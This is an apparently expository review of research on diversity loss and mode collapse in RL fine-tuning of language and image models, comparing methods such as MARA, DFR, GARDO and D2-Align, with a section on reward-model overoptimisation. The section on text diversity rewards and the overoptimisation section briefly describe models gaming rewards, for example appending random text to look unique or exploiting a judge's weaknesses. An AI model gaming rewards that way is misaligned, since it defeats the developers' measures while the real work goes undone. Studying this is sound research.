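In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to choose 1 or 2 at random. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, whichever number the model chose. They trained the model with several coefficients and random seeds. Under standard training, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still earned nearly the full reward.

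The standard runs only partly fit the theory. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that model almost always wrote 1, a run that stops writing 2 has gone past its optimum, and a run that settles on 2 has moved in the wrong direction. The training process must therefore cause some of this collapse, although changing the target prevented much of it.

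The second test used a reward model and creative questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts, then generated ten answers to each question in a separate test set and scored them with a different reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and compared the result with plain RLOO and with GRPO.

| Model | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of ten |
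|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of wording, but not the embedding distance, which measures differences in meaning. All four trained models scored below the original on that measure, and the differences among them are within the error of about 0.009. The count of distinct answers rose, but its error is about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version has a noticeable lead. This pattern makes sense because MARA balances individual strings without accounting for whether they mean the same thing.

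The third test, molecule design, used REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for language models that generate molecules as text. GX-Chen and colleagues gave it 10,000 reward evaluations on each of two tasks, which rewarded predicted binding to a protein and ease of synthesis. Adding MARA raised the number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on the first task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on the second. A stricter count, of molecules with clearly different structures, fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose from 35 to 36 on the second. When they doubled the setting that scales REINVENT's reward, REINVENT found more molecules without MARA than with it on the second task, 5,544 against 5,353. MARA's advantage in this test is small and depends on the settings.

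### What the optimum cannot explain

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* examines rewards that are always 1 or 0. If the reference model answers a problem correctly with probability q, the tilted distribution does so with probability

q·e^(1/β) / (1 − q + q·e^(1/β))

To reach 90% correct answers, β has to be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half of the time. If it is already right 90% of the time, β has to be infinite. The paper therefore recommends choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out and its correct answers in their original proportions. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, a β of 0.1 already gives 99.96% correct answers, so lowering β further hardly changes the optimum.

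This formula gives a success rate at least as high as the reference model's on every problem, so a model that reached the optimum could not have a lower pass@k than the reference model on any problem it trained on. But according to the paper, pass@k sometimes falls below the reference model's. The optimum can therefore explain why rare correct answers stay rare, but it can't explain why a model stops solving a problem.

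The paper's explanation is that the network may be unable to represent the optimum, so training moves toward the closest distribution it can represent. At small β, closeness depends almost entirely on the distribution's success rate, and memorising one correct answer is an easy way to succeed every time.

A toy model illustrates this. It writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and an output is correct if the first and last symbols match. The tuned model conditions each symbol only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when it writes the third. It can still guarantee a match by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222. At β = 0.1, 97% were 000, and its entropy was 0.22 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered reference model.

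Minimising the forward KL from the filtered reference model kept much more variety in the same restricted network, but the resulting model was correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the 35% it started from. Changing the divergence changed the compromise between variety and correctness without removing the network's limitation. Real language models have access to all the preceding text, so they are far less restricted than this one. But even a toy model with access to both earlier symbols collapsed at small β, which suggests that the course of training is another cause.

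### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the average in E[r]. A model learns from an outcome only when it samples it, so common outcomes influence training more. In their simplified model, each outcome i has its own logit, which changes at the rate

p_i · (r_i − average reward)

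Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.4, so the first answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.18 and the second's at 0.06. The more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues' equation describes an objective with reward alone, so it does not support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even with a KL penalty. The penalty adds a term that pulls the odds back toward the reference model's. With this term and exact gradients, training in this simplified model would end at the tilted distribution.

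Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The average scaled reward is R, the sum of all the outcomes' rewards, and the rate of change becomes

p_i · (r_i/p_i − R) = r_i − p_i · R

This is zero when p_i = r_i/R, so each outcome's final probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 get probabilities of 53% and 47%. Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. The tilted distribution behaves the opposite way. The number of poor outcomes also matters. If 1,000 mediocre outcomes each have a reward of 0.1 and ten excellent ones each have a reward of 1, the mediocre ones make up 91% of the output. The method is therefore safest when bad outcomes have a reward of exactly zero.

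Sinha and colleagues estimate each outcome's probability from its frequency in a GRPO group. If one correct answer appears 12 times among 16 samples and another appears four times, each copy of the first receives a reward of 1.33 and each copy of the second receives 4. They trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers, all of them listed. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method raised the share of valid answers that the model found from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing block structures, and from 9.5% to 61% on logical formulas.

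These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the puzzles suit the method because a program can tell whether two answers are the same. In open-ended writing, almost every response is unique, so each has the same frequency in its group and the scaling does not affect which responses GRPO reinforces. The results also varied with group size. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, with the same limit on the scaling, the share was 18% with groups of four, 44% with groups of 16 and 26% with groups of 32.

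Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on two molecule tasks. On the first, it found 7,371 good molecules and REINVENT found 5,695. On the second, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. REINVENT found thousands in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on a task with the same name as the second, but with a different protein and twice the budget. Its near-total failure in Sinha and colleagues' test therefore reflects the set-up as much as the objective.

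### Changing the divergence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, still see the choice of divergence as a neglected remedy for narrowing. Before training, they find the questions that the original model nearly always answers correctly and store some of its correct answers. On all other questions, they train for reward with no penalty. On the questions it already answers well, they use no reward and penalise either the forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that combines both directions, which in effect keeps training the model on its own earlier answers.

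Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries and then tested on Bird (which matches the training data), Spider (a different set of databases) and mathematics. The maths column averages pass@k scores over six tests, with k between 8 and 64. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
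| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward KL did no better than reverse KL at pass@16, but it had an advantage on tasks the model had not trained on. This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, because the optimum on a mastered question is the original model. Rehearsal stops the model forgetting what it could do but does not make rare answers more common. Li and colleagues also changed which questions the penalty applied to, so the gains may not come from the divergence alone. When they applied the reward and the Jensen-Shannon penalty to every question, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%.

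Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, change the divergence in a different place. They accept the filtered reference model as the right target and blame the loss of diversity on the way training approaches it. Their method minimises an α-divergence between the model and this target, which approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. Each correct sample gets the training signal

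(p_target/p)^(1−α) − 1, up to a maximum of 10

Here p_target is the answer's probability under the filtered reference model. At α = 0, a correct answer whose probability is a tenth of p_target gets a signal of 9, and one already at p_target gets zero. At α = 0.5, the first answer's signal is 2.2. When α is close to 1, all correct answers get almost the same signal, as in ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty.

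They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean and tested it on 200 new problems. GRPO without a KL penalty solved more problems than the original model on the first attempt, but fewer within 16 attempts. On one problem, all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical. Setting α to 0.25 solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method. Setting it to 0.999 gave first-attempt accuracy similar to that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

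The GRPO run that lost coverage had β = 0, so it had no target that preserved variety. A version with β = 0.1 kept far more problems solvable, though α = 0.25 still beat it. The experiment therefore supports controlling the divergence, but it's weak evidence that reverse KL causes collapse when β is above zero. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether α helps by changing the course of training or by changing the best distribution that a limited network can reach. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the choice of target matters most if networks are flexible enough to match it. Otherwise, the divergence determines which parts of the target the model misses.

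### Which distribution to aim for

Suppose the reference model gives a common correct answer 45% of the time, a rare correct answer 5% of the time and a wrong answer the other 50%. The table compares the targets, with β = 0.2 for methods that have a coefficient.

| Target | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 89.4% | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| Optimum with forward-KL penalty | 81.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
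| Filtered reference model | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| MARA | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.4% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 50% | 50% | 0% |

At odds of 10^43 to one, an output will almost never appear, even though any β above zero keeps it possible. The usual objective is easier to defend when rewards are equal. The rare answer in the table is twice as likely under the tilted distribution as under the reference model, though still less likely than the common answer.

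Whether equally rewarded answers should be equally likely depends on why the reference model prefers one of them. Kruszewski and colleagues argue for keeping the original proportions, because the filtered reference model is the closest distribution to the original that is always correct. If the request is for a random number, the model's preference for 1 is a defect. But if two proofs both pass the checker and one includes pointless steps, the preference for the other is worth keeping, and the reward doesn't distinguish them, since both receive 1.

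Equal weight is also a choice of target, and it can be a strange one for text. A correct answer can follow a huge number of introductions, most of them clumsy. MARA's exact optimum gives each of these strings the same probability, so most of its outputs would be clumsy. In practice, training reinforces only what the model samples, and a model that starts from the reference rarely samples the clumsy strings. MARA's good results on text therefore probably depend on stopping well short of the optimum. Inverse probability scaling avoids the problem by counting outcomes instead of strings, but someone then has to decide which differences between outputs matter.

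## The case for rewarding diversity directly

Other researchers propose measuring the variety of a model's outputs and adding that measurement to the objective. Passaro and colleagues, writing about image models, argue that the KL penalty controls variety only indirectly, partly because its usual form also penalises changes in how the model produces images, even when the finished images are the same. KL divergence also doesn't measure how similar images are to each other. If a model moves probability from one image to another that was equally likely under the reference model, the divergence changes by the same amount whether the second image is a near copy of the first or shows something different.

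### Turning a property of the whole distribution into a reward

Passaro and colleagues' method, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), adds a second penalty to the usual objective:

maximise E[r] − λ R(p) − β KL(p || p_ref)

R(p) is a number that depends on the whole output distribution, such as its distance from the reference distribution, and λ is its weight. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each image, but R describes all of them together. DFR therefore calculates how fast R would change if the model made one particular image slightly more often. This rate of change is the first variation of R. Its negative, r_R, acts as a bonus for that image, which gives

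effective reward(x) = r(x) + λ · r_R(x; p)

The optimum has the same form as the tilted distribution, with the effective reward in place of r:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(effective reward(x; p*)/β) / Z

p* now appears on both sides of the equation. An image's bonus depends on what else the model produces, so reweighting the reference model once can't give p*. Training approaches p* gradually, recalculating the bonuses as the model changes.

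The version that Passaro and colleagues favour sets R to the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distances within and between two sets of samples. Its bonus is simple:

r_MMD(x) = average distance from x to the model's own images − average distance from x to the reference model's images

The first term lowers the reward for an image that resembles many of the model's other images, which pushes the images apart. The second keeps them close to the reference model's images by lowering the reward for any image unlike what that model makes.

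Suppose the reference model makes three pictures, A, B and C, equally often, and each is at distance 1 from the other two. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. The bonus for each picture is then 1/3 minus its current probability. If the model makes A 99% of the time and B the other 1%, A's bonus is −0.66 and B's is 0.32. Multiplied by λ = 0.2, the difference gives B an advantage of about 0.2. This exceeds A's lead of 0.1 in reward, so training shifts probability to B. The table shows where training would end.

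| Setting | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.02, λ = 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.00003% | 0.999 |
| β = 0.114, λ = 0 | 67% | 28% | 5% | 0.957 |
| β = 0.02, λ = 0.2 | 71% | 29% | 0.03% | 0.971 |
| β = 0.02, λ = 1 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 0.910 |

The second and third rows have the same ratio of A to B. Reaching that ratio with the KL penalty alone requires a β nearly six times as large, and the model then also produces C, the poor picture, 5% of the time. The diversity bonus restores B while almost completely excluding C. But at λ = 1, C makes up 18% of the output, because the bonus for being different now offsets much of its lower reward.

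During training, DFR generates a group of images for each prompt and normalises their rewards as GRPO does. It then estimates each image's bonus, subtracts the group's average bonus, and adds λ times the result to the normalised reward. It uses only the bonus's value, so it doesn't need to differentiate the distance. The MMD version measures distances between the compressed images that Stable Diffusion works on internally, and needs only eight reference images per prompt. DFR keeps the usual penalty on the network's predictions, partly because it stabilises training.

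Passaro and colleagues tested two other choices of R. One is the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and the spread of image features in the two distributions. The other is DreamSim similarity, which gives a bonus with repulsion but no attraction. This bonus amounts to the same reward used in DRIFT, Liu and colleagues' method, which rewards each image for its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group.

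### The test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Passaro and colleagues added these bonuses to RAM, a fast algorithm that trains an image model on its own outputs, weighted by reward. They first tuned RAM with the KL penalty alone, varying β from 1 to 4 on GenEval and from 2 to 6 on a test of writing legible text in images. They ran each setting with three random seeds and the same computing budget.

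The comparison matched models on reward, using the first checkpoint from each run that reached a given score. This is fairer than comparing models after the same number of steps, because diversity usually falls as reward rises. A method that learns slowly would otherwise seem to preserve diversity only because it had changed the model less. A setting counted as reaching a score only if all three seeds did.

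The table gives DreamSim diversity, which was 0.302 for the original model on the GenEval prompts and 0.258 on the text prompts.

| Score reached | KL penalty alone | DFR with MMD | DFR with Fréchet distance | DFR with DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 0.95 | 0.163 (β = 1), 0.170 (β = 2), 0.184 (β = 3) | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.218 |
| GenEval 0.96 | 0.174 (β = 2) | 0.196 | 0.193 | 0.225 |
| Text accuracy 0.96 | 0.128 (β = 2), 0.185 (β = 4), 0.192 (β = 5) | 0.197 | 0.213 | 0.224 |

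On GenEval, raising β recovered only a little of the lost diversity. At a GenEval score of 0.96, all three versions of DFR did better than the KL penalty alone. The DreamSim version had 29% more diversity than the KL-only model and recovered about 40% of what that model had lost, while the MMD version recovered about 17%. At a score of 0.95, the MMD version's lead over β = 3 was 0.016, about the same as the variation between its seeds.

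The coefficient had a larger effect on the text task. Raising β from 2 to 5 increased diversity by 0.064, and adding the DreamSim bonus at β = 5 increased it by another 0.032. DFR's gain over a well-tuned penalty was 17%, but it would have appeared to be 75% if β = 2 had been the only baseline. The table omits β = 3 and β = 6 because some of those runs never reached the 0.96 threshold. The runs at β = 4 and β = 5 did reach it, so reaching the threshold evidently depends on more than the strength of the penalty.

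The DreamSim version has an advantage when diversity is measured with DreamSim. Passaro and colleagues reduce this advantage by measuring diversity with a branch of DreamSim that no version trained on, though both branches measure the same kind of visual similarity. The MMD version shows a smaller gain, but its result is easier to trust because it uses no image-recognition network. Diversity also improved on DrawBench, a set of general prompts unrelated to either task. For models trained to 0.96 on GenEval, DrawBench diversity was 0.213 with the KL penalty alone and between 0.221 and 0.240 with DFR.

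A model can gain variety without staying closer to the original model. On the text task, the DreamSim version had an FID from the original of 136, almost the same as the 137 of the KL-only model at β = 5. The two versions with attraction had lower FIDs, 125 and 121. Liu and colleagues found that DRIFT reduced FID by 5% to 9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium compared with other tuning methods, but increased it by 2% to 4% on version 1.5.

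The tilted distribution provably achieves the most reward for a given KL divergence, so DFR's optimum can't beat it by that standard. The argument for DFR is that users care about how much the pictures vary, and that more variety is worth some extra KL divergence.

DFR adds 3–9% to the time for each training step and gives developers another weight to choose. Passaro and colleagues say that λ must be tuned jointly with β, because a penalty for leaving the reference distribution preserves the original model's biases along with its diversity. The two weights' effects also overlap. On the text task, the MMD and Fréchet versions needed β = 4 to reach the threshold, while the DreamSim version could use β = 5, because attraction to the reference already restrains the model. The 3–9% figure doesn't include the extra trial runs needed to tune two weights instead of one.

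### Multiplying the reward by distinctness

Adding a bonus for diversity risks rewarding poor images for being unusual. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured using features from the vision network DINOv3. Among images with the same positive advantage, those further from their nearest neighbour therefore get a larger one after scaling. A below-average image keeps its negative advantage however unusual it is. MARA also raises rare good outputs relative to common ones, but it measures rarity by probability rather than content.

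GARDO also changes the KL penalty. It penalizes only the roughly 10% of images whose scores look least trustworthy, those that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models. When the model has drifted far enough from its reference, its current version becomes the new reference. Each reset allows more drift from the original model, so GARDO's β does not set a fixed tilted distribution as the target.

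He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The table gives the average pairwise distance between images, in hundredths, and a quality score from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training.

| Model | GenEval | Diversity | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.95 | 15.6 | 6.73 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division by σ | 0.81 | 21.73 | 10.17 |
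| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison, because the models have the same GenEval score and differ only in the diversity term. That term raised diversity by a quarter, to above the original model's level, and also improved quality. On the text task it raised diversity from 19.89 to 21.60, with nearly equal text accuracy (0.91 and 0.92). The model with β = 0.01 kept its diversity and had the best quality score, but it is a less useful comparison because it had learned much less of the task.

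The experiment may make GARDO look better than it is, for two reasons. He et al. measure diversity with the same kind of features that they reward in training. Also, because typical distances are only about 0.2, the formula as written shrinks most positive advantages to a fifth or less of their original size and leaves negative ones unchanged. The model therefore learns relatively more from its bad images than it would under plain GRPO, which may itself affect diversity. Multiplying every positive advantage by the same constant would test this.

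He and colleagues also tested for abilities that the original model lacked. They trained on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then tested on prompts asking for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% for GRPO with β = 0.04, 28% for GRPO without a penalty, and 38% for GARDO. A strong penalty can evidently keep a model from learning something new, but this test doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity term.

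### Correcting the reward instead

If outputs converge because the reward model gives one style higher scores, a better reward might restore variety without a diversity term. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that HPSv2.1, a common preference model, overrates glossy, overly smooth images. HPSv2.1 scores an image by comparing its embedding with the prompt's embedding. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy image's score, which suggests that shifting the prompt's embedding can counteract the bias.

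Their method, D2-Align, learns such a shift. It first freezes the image model and trains a single vector b, which it adds to and subtracts from the prompt's embedding to get two normalised versions, e₊ and e₋. The corrected embedding is

e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5

The method first trains b to maximize the corrected reward of the frozen model's images. It then fixes b and tunes the image model on this reward.

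Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts that request particular faces, artistic styles, layouts and lighting, and used it to compare versions of the image model FLUX. Of the four diversity measures, facial similarity is the only one where a lower score is better.

| Model | HPSv2.1 reward | Facial similarity | Style coverage | Layout spread | Variation in lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
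| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

D2-Align improved on the original model in every column, while both versions of GRPO lost variety. But D2-Align also had a lower reward than either GRPO version, so the rewards were not matched. An earlier checkpoint from a GRPO run might have had a reward of 0.343 and more variety than the final one. Chen and colleagues could reply that they distrust the uncorrected HPSv2.1 score, and D2-Align did score higher on other preference models. The benchmark also measures something different from DreamSim diversity. Its prompts describe different things, so a model could do well on it and still produce the same picture for every seed of a given prompt.

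### Gains without a diversity reward

Changes to training can also improve variety, which gives direct diversity rewards a stronger baseline to beat. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same reward but changes which denoising steps it trains. It starts with five of the 20 steps, spread across the whole process, then trains ten, 15 and finally all 20. It also carries four partly denoised images at a time, dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones, and the copies then develop separately.

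One comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4, tuned for CLIP score on prompts about animals doing human activities. At checkpoints matched in training but not in reward, DanceGRPO had a CLIP score of 0.389 and a diversity of 0.762, measured as the average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt. Adding iADD's two changes to GRPO gave 0.413 and 0.778. Because the more diverse model also has the higher reward, weaker training can't explain its greater diversity. The original iADD, which doesn't use GRPO, had a CLIP score of 0.383 and a diversity of 0.769, compared with 0.353 and 0.753 for Annealed Importance Guidance.

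In a separate experiment on 3D room layouts, Neupane and colleagues did match the reward. They asked for a TV stand facing a bed and stopped each method at the same average reward. Furniture collided in 59% of iADD's scenes, 63% and 64% of the scenes from two competing methods, and 54% of the original model's scenes. Collisions measure quality, so this result shows that iADD damaged the scenes less than the competing methods did, but it doesn't show that iADD's scenes were more varied.

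Two of the methods that Lee and colleagues redesigned for speed were already meant to preserve diversity. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) trains the network to follow an estimate of how future reward changes with the noisy image. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) also uses reward gradients, and reports the familiar result that a stronger reward speeds up training but reduces variety. The faster versions kept a competitive trade-off between reward and drift, but low drift doesn't guarantee variety.

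Passaro and colleagues measured the diversity of a separate redesign by Lee and colleagues, made for rewards without gradients. Its diversity was 0.142 at a GenEval score of 0.94, while the much slower Flow-GRPO had a diversity of 0.155 at a GenEval score of 0.95. Two other algorithms, AWM and DiffusionNFT, had diversities of 0.095 and 0.109. These figures come from single checkpoints with different penalties, but the gap between algorithms is larger than the gain from adding DFR to RAM. A diversity bonus is only one of several choices that determine how much diversity the model keeps.

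### A stronger KL penalty and image quality

The case for direct control also depends on the claim that strengthening the KL penalty isn't enough. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* by raising the penalty's weight a hundredfold in two steps. They tuned the image model Z-Image on four rewards and measured how sharp its images were and how well they followed detailed prompts. The table compares the weakest penalty (a weight of 0.0001) with the strongest (0.01).

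| Training reward | Reward, weakest to strongest penalty | Prompt-following | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.938 to 0.952 | 79.8 to 83.3 | 208 to 331 |
| PickScore | 0.842 to 0.830 | 82.8 to 82.2 | 229 to 443 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.377 to 0.350 | 80.4 to 82.8 | 928 to 875 |
| Three rewards combined | 1.456 to 1.407 | 85.8 to 85.7 | 755 to 954 |

The stronger penalty did not consistently improve quality. With GenEval as the reward, it improved prompt-following, but sharpness fell by half, to 108, at the middle weight before rising again. With HPSv2.1, the strongest penalty reduced both the reward and sharpness. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the direction of a model's drift matters as well as the distance. Their method pushes training along the difference between the original model's prompted and unprompted predictions, the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies.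 With GenEval, it gave a reward of 0.960 and a sharpness of 841.

This supports the complaint that KL divergence is a blunt control, but it isn't evidence for diversity rewards, because Zheng and colleagues didn't measure diversity. They also ran GARDO as a baseline, and its reward was the lowest of the five methods in all four settings. On GenEval, it was 0.758, against 0.938 for the default penalty. GARDO's good results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium may not hold for other models without further tuning.

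### Diversity rewards for text

Training can also reward quality and diversity jointly. One way is to sample several responses to a prompt and set each one's reward to its quality multiplied by the share of the others that differ from it. Suppose a model writes eight correct solutions to a geometry problem, six using algebra and two using a diagram. Each algebraic solution differs from two of the other seven and gets a reward of 0.29, while each solution with a diagram differs from six and gets 0.86. Training therefore favours the less common method until the two are about equally frequent. A wrong solution has a quality of zero, so it gets no reward however original it is.

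It is hard to define what counts as different. If the program compares word sequences, a model can answer correctly and then add random text. The checker grades only the answer, so quality stays at 1, and the random endings make every response look unique. In the example, all six algebraic solutions would earn the full reward of 1 without any change in method. Multiplying doesn't prevent this, because it withholds the bonus only from wrong answers.

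Penalising irrelevant text closes this particular loophole. A separate model that judges whether two solutions use the same method would be harder to fool, but training would also favour solutions that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Shypula and colleagues raised the same problem about measuring diversity, and it is worse here because training rewards the model for exploiting the measure.

Mode-conditioned training needs no reward for diversity. The developer labels each training solution by approach, puts the label at the start, and trains the model to follow the label it is given. At sampling time, the user divides the attempts among the labels.

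Suppose that a model uses algebra 95% of the time and a diagram 5% of the time, and that a certain problem can be solved only with a diagram, which works in half of attempts. Eight ordinary samples solve the problem 18% of the time. If four of the eight are given a diagram label and the model follows it, the chance rises to 94%. The model can collapse to a single style within each label and still keep both approaches. Labels work only if someone can identify the useful approaches before training, whereas a diversity reward can, at least in principle, encourage approaches that nobody has listed.

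## How strong is too strong when the reward is only a proxy

Increasing the reward strength never lowers the average of the score being optimised. If that score is only a proxy, the true reward can fall while the proxy keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. When this happens, outputs at high reward strength are worse as well as less varied. How strong a developer can safely make the reward depends on the quality of the proxy, and so on the preference data used to build it.

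### A reward model in place of human judges

Tracing this decline with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the true reward. The judge chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The true reward rose at first and later fell.

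One of Gao and colleagues' test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a true reward of 0.48. Among 100, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the true reward to −0.34. Among 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a true reward of 0.55. The judge that assigns the true reward scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this gap between the judge and what people want.

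### Where the true reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and count that model's true reward as zero. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward R follows

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger a makes early gains faster, and a larger b makes the decline start earlier. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

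For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the entire gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. The gain disappears at e times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

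If x is the distance divided by the distance at which the gain peaks, the fraction of the peak gain achieved is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever the values of a and b.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
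| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses 5–9% of the gain, while going to double loses 8–17%, and the losses grow quickly beyond that. A developer who is unsure of the ideal should therefore choose a somewhat weaker reward, even if variety doesn't matter.

With a better proxy, true reward peaks at a higher KL divergence. In the best-of-n formula, halving b while keeping a fixed doubles the maximum true reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though these were the only two sizes compared.

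A KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variances, selecting outputs for a high proxy score still raises the true reward, though only by half as much as the score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

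### What the KL penalty contributed

Gao and colleagues set β to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied it in a separate experiment, the true reward depended only on the KL divergence the model had reached. The penalty made the model settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected true reward like stopping training early would.

At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in true reward. This is compatible with the proof that the tilted distribution is optimal, because that proof concerns the reward in the objective, which here is the proxy. Training with a penalty may come closer to the highest proxy reward possible at a given KL divergence.

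Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It also comes from one size of language model and one size of proxy, and PPO already limits how much the model changes in each update. Too much drift still lowered the true reward, so the experiment gives no reason to stop limiting drift. But it suggests that β offered no protection beyond that limit.

### The same curve in other methods

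DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Most runs with a small β did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

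Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right.

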